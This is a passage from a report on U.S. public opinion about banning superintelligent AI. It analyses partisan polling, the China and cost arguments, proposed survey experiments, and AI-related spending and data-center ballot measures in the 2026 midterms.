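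Some polls, however, find bipartisan support for regulating AI. A Vanderbilt University poll found slightly more support among Republicans than among Democrats (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, 2026). Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that the parties agreed on strict government regulation. In that survey, 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans believed AI would threaten humanity's future.

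The largest partisan gap on regulation appears in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), where 77 percent of Democrats but 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little. That question was about the government's record, and Trump had been president for a year, so some Republicans who want stricter rules may have been reluctant to criticize him.

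There is good evidence that people's view of government depends on who runs it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares surveys from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and February 2026. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. By 2026, the share had fallen to 61 percent among Republicans and risen to 74 percent among Democrats. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, confidence could fall again among Republicans, even those who still fear superintelligence.

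The table also includes a Gallup survey on slower development, a Fox News (2026) poll on putting the public interest first, and *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) supplies the figures on how serious people think the risks are.

| Date | Pollster | Position | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
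|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gallup | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 79% |
| Feb. 2026 | Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 74% | – | 61% |
| Feb. 2026 | Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 65% | – | 53% |
| Feb.–Mar. 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 72% | 53% |
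| Mar. 2026 | Vanderbilt University | Regulate AI | 56% | – | 61% |
| May 2026 | Fox News | Put the public interest first | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | 84% | – | 83% |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Formal safety review before release | 76% | 63% | 64% |
| Sept. 2026 | Data for Progress | Ban on superintelligence plus a temporary pause | 72% | 70% | 63% |
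| Sept. 2026 | *Trump and AI* | Safety over innovation | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Sept. 2026 | YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% |

The last row is the most worrying for advocates of a ban. Republicans mostly give the same answers as Democrats on policy, but far fewer of them think the danger is very serious. People who hold a view weakly are easier to persuade when a politician they like takes the other side. The parties also disagree about working with other countries, which a global ban would require. In Fox News's May poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently.

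### Whether AI could go the way of climate change

In the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers when pollsters asked whether global warming had begun. Over the next decade, politicians and commentators in each party took opposite sides and many voters followed them, until party became one of the best predictors of what an American thought about the climate. This happened even though the Republican Newt Gingrich and the Democrat Nancy Pelosi appeared together in a 2008 advertisement calling for action. Bannon and Sanders sharing a stage doesn't guarantee that support for banning superintelligent AI will stay bipartisan either.

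Most people don't study a new issue in detail, so they rely on cues from politicians they trust. In a HuffPost experiment about a nonexistent law, many Republicans opposed repealing the law after hearing that Obama wanted to repeal it. People could follow such cues on superintelligence too, because the issue is unfamiliar.

Trump has already given Republicans a cue by calling fears about AI a hoax and comparing people who warn about AI to people who warn about climate change. Among progressives, Sanders has urged candidates to start talking about the issue immediately (Wu 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). The ban's 63 percent support among Republicans may not last if they come to see it mainly as a Sanders project.

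Some conservative media are encouraging that view. The Daily Wire argued that one anti-AI group with conservative branding was really left-wing, partly because its website used Action Network, an organizing platform for progressive causes. A group's choice of software is poor evidence of what its members believe, but the article gives conservative readers a reason to distrust the whole cause.

Views of the industry have begun to diverge as well. In 2024, Pew Research Center found that 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Two years later, that share had fallen by 7 points among Republicans and risen by 6 among Democrats. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that in April, 53 percent of Republican voters had a favorable opinion of AI, while 61 percent of Democrats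 had an unfavorable one.

There is also good evidence that most Republicans have not yet taken Trump's side. The interviews for *Trump and AI* took place on September 15 and 16, just after his "hoax" remark. Among Republicans, 77 percent approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and 42 percent were not sure. Republicans put safety ahead of innovation by 73 to 18 percent.

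Many Republicans who support safety rules may not have noticed a conflict with the president. In the same poll, 28 percent of Republicans thought Trump gave priority to safety and another 30 percent didn't know. Two days is also too short for a remark to change many minds. Trump has since made his message less clear by saying that he doesn't mind guardrails, and Republicans who like both him and safety rules have not had to choose between them.

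Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans see an advantage for either party on the issue. An April Fox News poll put Democrats ahead 51 to 46 percent, within the margin of error. Polls in September gave conflicting results. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a New York Times/Siena poll with a small Republican lead, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published a week later, found a significant Democratic lead.

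Voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI by 42 to 29 percent in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). This lead may have had little to do with AI, since the same voters preferred a Democratic House by almost the same margin, 51 to 39 percent. Another 29 percent saw no difference between the parties on AI or gave no opinion, a larger share than on any of the other six issues in the poll.

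The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on eight issues, and it calls AI the least polarized of them. Seventy-three percent of Democrats said she would have done better on AI regulation, compared with 8 percent of Republicans. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but it is still very large, and it shows how readily people divide over AI when the question is about Trump.

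### What a split would look like

The clearest sign that the issue was becoming partisan would be a change among Republicans alone. Suppose Data for Progress repeated its September question and found that Republican support had fallen from 63 to 50 percent, while Democratic support stayed around 72 percent. With about 430 Republicans in each poll, chance could explain a drop of 6 points or slightly more, but not 13. If support fell equally in both parties, people would more likely have become less afraid of superintelligent AI or more concerned about the cost of a ban.

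A partisan split might show up earlier in opinions of Trump's AI policy. If the 42 percent of Republicans who were unsure began to approve of it, and fewer Republicans put safety first, Republicans would probably be following the president. Pollsters should look first at Republicans who follow politics closely, because they are the most likely to have heard what Trump thinks.

An experiment could measure the risk before any of this happens. A pollster would describe the same conditional ban to all Republican respondents, tell a random third that Sanders supports it, tell another third that Bannon does, and name nobody to the rest. If the Sanders group were 20 points less favorable than the group that heard no name, that would mean Republican support depends heavily on who is asking for the ban. The Bannon group's answers would show whether an endorsement from the right could prevent that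 loss.

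## Whether support survives the China argument and the cost of a ban

A voter might stop supporting a ban because a politician they trust opposes it, or because they hear a good argument against it. The opponents' best arguments are that China would build superintelligence anyway, and that Americans would lose growth and medical progress. None of the main polls on a ban included either argument, but pollsters have used both in broader questions about AI policy.

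### Polls that mention China

In late June 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans whether they preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to AI or "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" so that the United States would get extremely powerful AI first. TIME reports that 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred the careful approach. However, the question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone worried about China could choose it for that reason alone.

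In December 2025, Fox News polled 1,001 voters drawn at random from a national voter file. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 favored a careful approach to manage potential risks to the United States, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Because the sample was random, the known faults of opt-in panels can't explain the result.

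Neither question said that caution would make the United States lose its lead. Change Research, a polling firm, raised that possibility in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the lead in AI might go to China. The text of the article doesn't say how large the majority was, which matters because a figure of 52 percent would mean that the China argument had come close to outweighing support for stricter rules.

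In March 2025, Change Research found that most voters supported stricter AI rules that would make American companies less competitive, and that most also wanted America to keep its lead over China.

The share of people who care strongly about that lead depends on how pollsters measure it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed from June 22 to 28 said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too or not at all important. The Associated Press and NORC got a similar result in September, when slightly fewer than half rated competing with China as extremely or very important for government policy on AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

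RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports results close to Pew's, though its title suggests more enthusiasm. In RAND's survey, 72 percent of 2,000 adults rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. A 6 is probably closer to "somewhat important" than to "crucial", and 77 percent of Pew's respondents said leadership was at least somewhat important.

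Pew also found that only 12 percent of Americans thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, while 36 percent thought China was ahead and 33 percent were not sure. Trump's claim that the country leads "by a lot" has evidently not convinced many people. Opponents who warn that a ban would give up America's lead may have to persuade voters that the lead exists. They could also argue that stopping is too risky for a country that is already behind.

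### What a choice between care and speed leaves out

Some pollsters mentioned slower progress but not China. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and Gallup asked a similar question a year earlier.

| Date | Pollster | Sample | Cautious option | Stated drawback or alternative | For caution | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
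| June 2024 | AI Policy Institute | 1,040 Americans | Careful, controlled approach | Being first to extremely powerful AI | 75% of each party | – |
| 2025 | Gallup | US adults | Rules for safety and data security | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Dec. 2025 | Fox News | 1,001 registered voters | Careful approach to manage risks | Staying ahead of countries like China | 80% | 20% |
| Apr. 2026 | Change Research | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules | Possibly losing the lead to China | Majority | – |
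| Sept. 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults | Independent safety standards | Slower development | 86% | 9% |

In every row, the cautious option would let American companies keep improving AI, so they could still reach superintelligence, though perhaps later than a reckless rival. A ban would rule that out, and an American ban without a treaty would leave China free to build superintelligence alone. A voter could choose care over speed in all five polls and still oppose such a ban, because they thought the most dangerous outcome would be a world where only China had superintelligence.

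The other option also poorly describes what opponents of a ban want, since few of them argue for developing AI as fast as possible whatever the risk. Amodei, for example, wants binding rules and a slower pace but rejects a pause, partly because of China. A poll that offers only caution or speed would count people who share his view on the cautious side.

No survey or experiment found for this report, including in academic work from 2025 and 2026, asks Americans whether they would ban superintelligence if China kept building it. None compares an international ban with a unilateral one, or asks about a ban that would cause a stated loss of income, jobs, savings or medical progress.

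*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) comes close to the second of these. Respondents rated their agreement with a ban on developing general AI smarter than humans and with a global ban on data centers large enough to train it. But the researchers averaged these answers with a third, about sentient machines, into a single score for each person, which cannot show whether people cared if other countries joined in.

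An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, gives some idea of how far the China argument could move opinion. The project asked people about the pace of AI development before and after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader. Afterward, two-thirds still did not choose policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, but 33 percent did. The pollsters call that a 14 percent increase, presumably meaning 14 points, from 19 percent.

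If the same argument moved 14 points from support to opposition on the Sanders-Casar package, the result would change from 68–25 to 54–39. A drop of that size in Bryson Gillette's September poll would leave only 44 percent opposed to companies building superintelligence. These estimates are very rough. Respondents apparently heard the warning about China without a rebuttal, which would exaggerate its effect. But a ban could give China a much bigger advantage than slower development would, so the argument might be more persuasive against a ban.

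### A treaty or an American ban

Advocates would answer the China argument with a treaty, and there is some evidence that Americans like the idea of limits on every country. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2024 poll, 50 percent wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23 percent wanted to outpace China by building one as fast as possible. This may be the best sign so far that a ban covering all countries could be more popular than a race. But in the question, the United States would prevent such systems by enforcing "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements", so respondents could have had safety standards in mind rather than a ban. The question also described the United States imposing limits on other countries, whereas a treaty would require China's agreement.

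In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) used the RAND survey to study whom Americans would trust to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Of those who chose a type of organization, more than half picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership. The paper treats both as collaborative, but a public-private partnership could be between the US government and OpenAI, with no other country involved. The question also assumed that someone would build the systems.

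Worry about China seems to make people favor national control. For each extra point of concern on the 0-to-10 scale, the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" rose by about 14 percent, after adjustment for age, income and other factors. The odds of choosing a multinational partnership did not change significantly.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested the same preference in seven countries with a conjoint experiment, in which people judge packages of rules whose features vary at random, so researchers can isolate the effect of each feature. It found only a modest preference for international over national regulation of AI in workplaces and policing, but a stronger one for military AI. The military result is probably more relevant to superintelligence, since the China argument is largely about military power.

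Distrust of China is a more obvious problem for a treaty. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 74 percent of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. Many of them might still accept a treaty if inspectors could catch cheating, just as people sign contracts with companies they don't trust.

### How the Maryland survey tested a treaty

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has a better way to measure what people think after hearing objections. Respondents read a briefing on a proposal, judge how convincing the arguments on each side are, and only then say whether they favor it. Experts from both sides check beforehand that the material is accurate and the arguments are the strongest available.

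Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,202 adults from July 30 to August 7, 2025. One proposal was for the United States to work toward a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on targets without human control, and an international agency to enforce it. Respondents read arguments against the treaty, which were that such weapons might reduce civilian casualties and that enemies who used them could gain the upper hand if the United States restrained itself and its allies. Between 60 and 64 percent found each of these arguments convincing, while between 74 and 81 percent were convinced by the arguments in favor, including that the weapons might get out of control. In the end, 74 percent favored the treaty.

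Sixty percent of respondents found the upper-hand argument convincing and 74 percent favored the treaty, so at least 34 percent must have done both. They decided that other considerations outweighed the objection, which is much better evidence of durable support than a yes from someone who has never heard it.

The same survey asked about a domestic proposal to require AI programs that make life-changing decisions, in areas such as healthcare and hiring, to pass a government test before use. Majorities of 59 to 69 percent found the arguments against this convincing, including that so much caution would hurt innovation, but 79 percent still favored the test.

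The treaty result warrants caution. The Program for Public Consultation recruited from opt-in panels, and support was down seven points from 81 percent in 2024. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but some of it may come from a change in who took part, since the earlier survey interviewed 3,610 registered voters and the later one sampled from all adults.

Opinion on military AI also depends on the details. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, asked about six military uses that differed in lethality and human control, and found the public "conditionally permissive". Someone might favor a treaty in principle and still accept a particular weapon. But another American poll is consistent with Maryland's. Public Citizen cites a February 2026 survey from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, in which only 21 percent supported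 developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons.

The biggest limitation of the Maryland result for the debate on superintelligence is that the proposal was for a treaty. If other countries had refused to sign, the United States would have lost little by trying. The 74 percent figure therefore does not show whether Americans would give up autonomous weapons while China kept building them.

### A similar test for superintelligence

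A pollster could adapt the Maryland design to a superintelligence ban and randomly assign respondents to different conditions to measure how each affects support. With about 3,000 respondents, the survey might work as follows.

1. Everyone reads a definition of superintelligence and learns that nobody has built it and that today's AI would stay legal.
2. Half of the sample gives a first opinion on a ban. The other half doesn't, because some people stick to their first answer in order to seem consistent.
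3. Everyone rates arguments that supporters and opponents of a ban have helped to write. These would include the danger of losing control, the military advantage China might gain, and the medical advances a ban might delay.
4. Each respondent then judges one of three bans, chosen at random. The first is an American ban while China continues. The second is a treaty binding both countries, with inspectors who would almost certainly detect a secret project. The third is the same treaty with inspectors who might miss one.
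5. A separate random draw decides whether the question mentions no cost, a yearly loss of income for each household, or a five-year delay in new medical treatments.

With 1,000 people judging each version of the ban, the margin of error for the difference in support between any two versions would be about 4.4 percentage points. Suppose support were 70 percent for the well-inspected treaty, 58 percent for the weaker treaty and 42 percent for the American ban. A ban would then have majority support only if it also bound China, and advocates would do better to pursue the treaty before domestic legislation. If support were 65 percent for all three, even the strongest form of the China argument would not have reduced support.

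The question would need to state the cost as an amount people can relate to. If a ban lowered economic growth by half a percentage point a year, the economy would be about 5 percent smaller after ten years than it would otherwise have been. In an economy of $30 trillion with 130 million households, that is more than $11,000 per household per year. Nobody knows whether a ban would cost this much, or anything at all. But people who accept safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" have not said whether they would accept a loss like that. The pollster could vary the amount at random to find the cost at which a ban loses majority support.

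Researchers saw the need for questions like these early on. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a survey experiment on an arms race between the two countries and concludes that explaining the danger of such a race requires explaining the policy trade-offs.

### What people think they would lose

Until someone runs such a test, the best clue to how people would react to the cost of a ban is what they expect from AI. The public mostly doesn't believe in the economic benefits that opponents of a ban describe. Balara reports that in an April 2026 Fox News poll, 42 percent of voters said AI hurts the national economy and 27 percent said it helps. On job creation, 56 percent said it hurts and 21 percent said it helps. Someone who expects AI to destroy jobs may see slower progress as a benefit. A warning about retirement savings could do more to weaken support for a ban, because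 people who fear for their jobs can still own shares in AI companies through a pension.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how the public expects AI to affect 13 areas over the next ten years, based on two surveys of about 1,300 adults each. Medical research was the only area in which more people expected a positive effect than a negative one, by 57 to 16 percent. For the economy, 19 percent expected a positive effect and 38 percent a negative one, and for jobs the split was 12 to 58 percent. Of a ban's possible drawbacks, a delay in new treatments is therefore probably the most likely to weaken support.

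An opposition campaign about cancer cures and China would probably reduce support for a ban most among people aged 50 and older. Sixty-three percent of them expected AI to help medical research, compared with 43 percent of adults under 30. Older people also cared more about beating China. In Pew's June survey, 56 percent of those 65 and older said American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

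In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 5 percent of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on US competition with China, 43 percent expected a negative effect, and 30 percent were not sure. The China argument may therefore gain little from hopes that AI will strengthen the country's position. The negative answers are hard to interpret because respondents could expect China to pull ahead, which would favor a race, or the rivalry to become more dangerous, which would favor a treaty.

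Many people think AI already helps them personally. In a June 2026 poll of 1,033 registered voters by the consultancy Narrative Strategies, 46 percent said AI was making their life better and 11 percent said worse. People seem more pessimistic about its effect on everyone else. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that about a quarter of Americans considered AI very or extremely risky for themselves, and about a quarter considered it very or extremely beneficial. When asked about society, 49 percent considered it that risky and 26 percent considered it that beneficial. If voters believed a ban would take away the tools they use now, many would think they had something to lose.

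### Whether heavy users are less willing to restrict AI

People who use AI more might object more to limits on it. To test this, the Annenberg Public Policy Center divided the adults in its June–July 2026 survey by how often they had used AI in the past month. About a third were heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day.

| Regulation of AI so far | Heavy users | Light users | Non-users |
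|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 63% | 70% | 71% |
| About right | 29% | 21% | 15% |
| Too much | 6% | 8% | 13% |

Heavy users were seven points less likely than light users to want more regulation. Chance could produce a gap of about that size, but the gap was ten points in the February–March survey, so the difference is probably real. It is small compared with how much the groups agree. Heavy users were also the least likely to say that the government had regulated too much. Those who did not want stricter rules were mostly satisfied with the present ones.

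Fifty-seven percent of these heavy users expected AI to hurt employment, almost the same share as among non-users. Sixty percent opposed new data centers in their area, even though chatbots depend on them, compared with 64 percent of non-users. But 72 percent expected AI to help medical research, compared with 31 percent of non-users, so a ban that delayed treatments might divide the two groups more than regulation does.

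*Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. But RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI applications cared more about American leadership in the field, even after adjusting for sex, education and age. They were no more worried than others about Chinese leadership. RAND interprets this as a sign that they saw an opportunity in the technology itself. If so, arguments about the benefits America would miss might persuade them more than arguments about China's gains.

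Public concern about AI has risen along with its use. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that use was rising while opinions of AI were getting worse. In the December Fox News poll, 48 percent of voters used AI at least monthly, up 6 points since June, and 63 percent were extremely or very worried about it, up 7 points in two years. Voters under 30 were three times as likely as those 65 and older to use AI every month, and were also more likely to favor the careful approach over staying ahead of China.

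## Whether voters act on the issue at elections

Support for a ban on superintelligence does not necessarily affect how people vote. The U.S. midterm elections of November 3, 2026, were the first national test of whether it does, because candidates argued about AI in many races. Democrats won both houses of Congress. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, cites an early Associated Press count in which at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands. The House total later passed 40. A swing that large makes it hard to tell how much any single issue contributed.

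### Fifty-six percent or 1 percent

Gage reports that 56 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centers were crucial or a major influence on how they voted. But in a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican research firm, 1 percent named AI as what drove their vote. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) quotes Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, calling AI "literally the bottom option".

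Both results can be right, because the pollsters measured different things. In the exit poll, a voter could give the same high rating to several issues. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #85* that even more people cited government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. Cygnal's figure counts only people who put AI ahead of everything else. A voter who was uneasy about AI but more concerned about prices could therefore be among NBC's 56 percent but not Cygnal's 1 percent.

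Ratings tend to exaggerate an issue's influence, since respondents can call it a major factor without choosing it over other issues. Asking for a single top issue tends to understate that influence, because it leaves out people's second and third concerns. Concern about AI can also be counted under another issue. In an NBC poll in October, only 3 percent of voters named AI data centers as the country's most important issue, but Reason notes that the largest group named the cost of living, and that people's main complaint about data centers is their effect on electricity prices.

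Legislators care about how many votes their position on AI would change. Neither question measured this, but the top-issue question is the better guide, because someone who ranks AI fourth will seldom abandon a candidate they prefer on the first three issues. For example, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which most Republicans opposed a new data center in their own area. They still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, even though the Republican president was promoting data centers. The share of votes that AI could change is probably above 1 percent, but much closer to 1 percent than to 56 percent.

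When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Many people would apparently welcome tough action on AI but would not vote for or against a politician because of it. A legislator would therefore risk few votes by either ignoring them or supporting a ban.

### An example with 100 voters

Suppose that 68 of 100 voters favor a ban, 25 oppose it and 7 are undecided, the same split Data for Progress found on the Sanders-Casar package. Their representative opposes the ban, and a challenger supports it. Before the ban came up, the representative led by 52 votes to 48.

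If only one of the 100 voters chooses a candidate based on AI, the worst outcome for the representative is that this voter supports the ban and switches to the opponent. The representative still wins, 51 to 49. The other 67 supporters of the ban may be disappointed, but their votes don't change. The representative loses at most one vote, and might gain campaign help from the AI industry and avoid a quarrel with a president who opposes a ban.

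If ten people vote on AI, the result depends on which ten. Suppose they were evenly divided between the two candidates before.

| Voters who decide on AI | Their view of a ban | Representative | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | 51 | 49 |
| 10 | 7 for, 3 against | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | All for | 47 | 53 |
| 10 | All against | 57 | 43 |

If the ten voters hold roughly the same views as everyone else, a representative who ignores the majority turns a fairly safe lead into a tie. If all ten support the ban, that representative loses the seat. But if the ten work for AI companies or own shares in them, opposing the ban would win votes even though 68 of the 100 favor it. Advocates therefore need to know who feels strongly about a ban, as well as how many people say they support one.

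Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so 1 percent of voters could defeat a candidate who would otherwise win by less than 2 points. In a district where 300,000 people vote, 3,000 of them could overturn a lead of almost 6,000. But voters have reason to switch over AI only if the candidates take different positions on it.

### What the super PACs bought

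Gage reports that super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million by November 6. The industry side, which wants light regulation, spent $27.9 million, and groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, the data come from Federal Election Commission filings and cover a selected list of groups.

Another tracker, run by the writer Molly White, puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The two trackers may include different groups, or one may not yet have recorded some of the spending. In the South Carolina Senate race alone, Gage found $3.2 million of industry money in the federal record but $4.8 million in press reports. The groups' post-election filings were not due until December 3, so $72.3 million is a good estimate rather than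 a final figure.

The industry side had raised far more than it spent on candidates. Leading the Future and its affiliates announced in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is five times the industry side's recorded spending in these races. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that groups focused on AI safety were still far behind in fundraising in July. Even so, they and their allies ended up outspending the industry on candidates.

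Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, where a win is little evidence of influence. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* makes the same point about the spring primaries, in which the network's Republican arm spent $747,550 on Chris Gober, a Texas candidate whose race was never close. According to Gage, the network entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them.

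The main network on the safety side is Public First, whose nonprofit arm received $40 million from Anthropic. The Democrats it backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. The table lists the candidates Gage names for Public First and Leading the Future, except those Leading the Future backed in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won: Moskowitz | Lost: Graham, Flint, Buckhout |
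| Public First | Won: Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks, Wiener | Won: Ricketts. Lost: De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer |

Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 12 of these 13 candidates. Predicting that every candidate backed by the safety network would win and every candidate backed by the industry network would lose would have been right for 8. In Florida's 25th district, the networks backed opposing candidates, and the industry's choice, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, won. The results don't show that money from either network changed an outcome.

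Two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked candidates over AI. By Gage's count, all 11 of their targets lost, but this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans, in a terrible year for Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. A national swing to the Democrats can't explain his loss, but one case is too few to show that the attacks worked.

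A finding in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) has a similar problem. The magazine had scored every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose were "AI boosters". This would be evidence that voters punished boosters only if boosters made up a smaller share of the Republicans who survived equally difficult races.

Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, reports that Public First and Leading the Future spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on ads that largely avoided AI. A voter swayed by an ad about taxes or immigration was not responding to the sponsor's views on AI. The groups evidently thought other subjects would persuade voters better than AI would.

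Party affiliation could not explain the result of the primary for New York's 12th district, because every candidate was a Democrat. The industry-backed group Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who cared about the issue did not have to choose Bores.

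None of this spending was about whether to ban superintelligence. Public First wants binding safeguards, so even if all its candidates had won, it would have been a victory for mandatory safety standards rather than a ban.

### The votes on data centers

Voters acted much more directly on data centers. Local ballots in ten states carried 41 measures on them in November, and the side opposed to development won 40. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures restricting data centers or expressing opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. Reason, counting the day after the election, reported two wins for the industry instead of one.

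The measures varied in severity. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), while a narrower measure in Perry, Ohio, set conditions for large operators seeking tax breaks. Places that hold such votes are probably more hostile to data centers than average, but the exit polls also found that large majorities across the country opposed having one nearby.

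These decisions are poor evidence about superintelligence, even though some of them may reduce a town's jobs or tax revenue, because people had other reasons to vote as they did. Brookings' *why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes a Washington Post analysis of candidates' online posts, in which the complaints included electricity costs, land, water and a lack of jobs. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption".

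A local ban on data centers also does nothing to prevent superintelligence if the company can build in the next county, so it might satisfy someone worried about their well running dry but not someone worried about human extinction.

Some of the hostility to data centers seems to be about AI itself. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, people were less eager to keep new data centers out if there were AI guardrails, even though the guardrails would not have saved any water. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless", and some apparently suspected that the buildings would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the same Newsweek panel that voters felt the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. Such feelings could lead people to support a superintelligence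 ban, but they could just as easily lead them to support rules on layoffs or privacy.

Even the Future of Life Institute did not present the results as a vote for its ban. Michael Kleinman, its head of US policy, said that the "pro-human movement is winning" and that voters wanted strong guardrails and accountability. The grievances he listed were AI companions for children, the replacement of workers and unwanted data centers.

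The data center campaign shows that an issue can worry politicians even when few people name it as their main concern. During the campaign, the Republican Senate committee called data centers a "sleeper issue", according to MPR News' *Politics and Election News* (2026). It warned the technology industry in a memo that a defeat for Husted would make politicians nationwide wary of data centers. Husted had championed them as Ohio's lieutenant governor, but by then he was sponsoring a bill to protect households from the higher electricity rates they can cause. He still lost, and other politicians may now act as if data centers were the reason, whether or not they were.

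Democrats saw an electoral opportunity in opposing data centers. Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, almost twice what all the AI super PACs in Gage's total spent on all subjects combined. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centers. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that an exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power gave the party a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters.

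It is less clear whether the advertising won votes. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centers, which left Democrats little to distinguish themselves with. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, for example, had grown more skeptical of them before he lost. Another possible explanation is that Democrats used these ads most where they expected difficult races.

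### Michigan's Senate race

The Michigan Senate race came closest to a vote on superintelligence. The Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, was already talking about the danger of AI in the primary. *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that he wanted the public to own a stake in technology companies, while his rivals proposed guardrails. He went further during the general election, and on September 10 Common Dreams reported in *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity'* (2026) that he supported a pause. The next day he held a town hall with Michigan State University students, who he said wanted restrictions on AI's "existential risk" (Roth, 2026, *El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI*).

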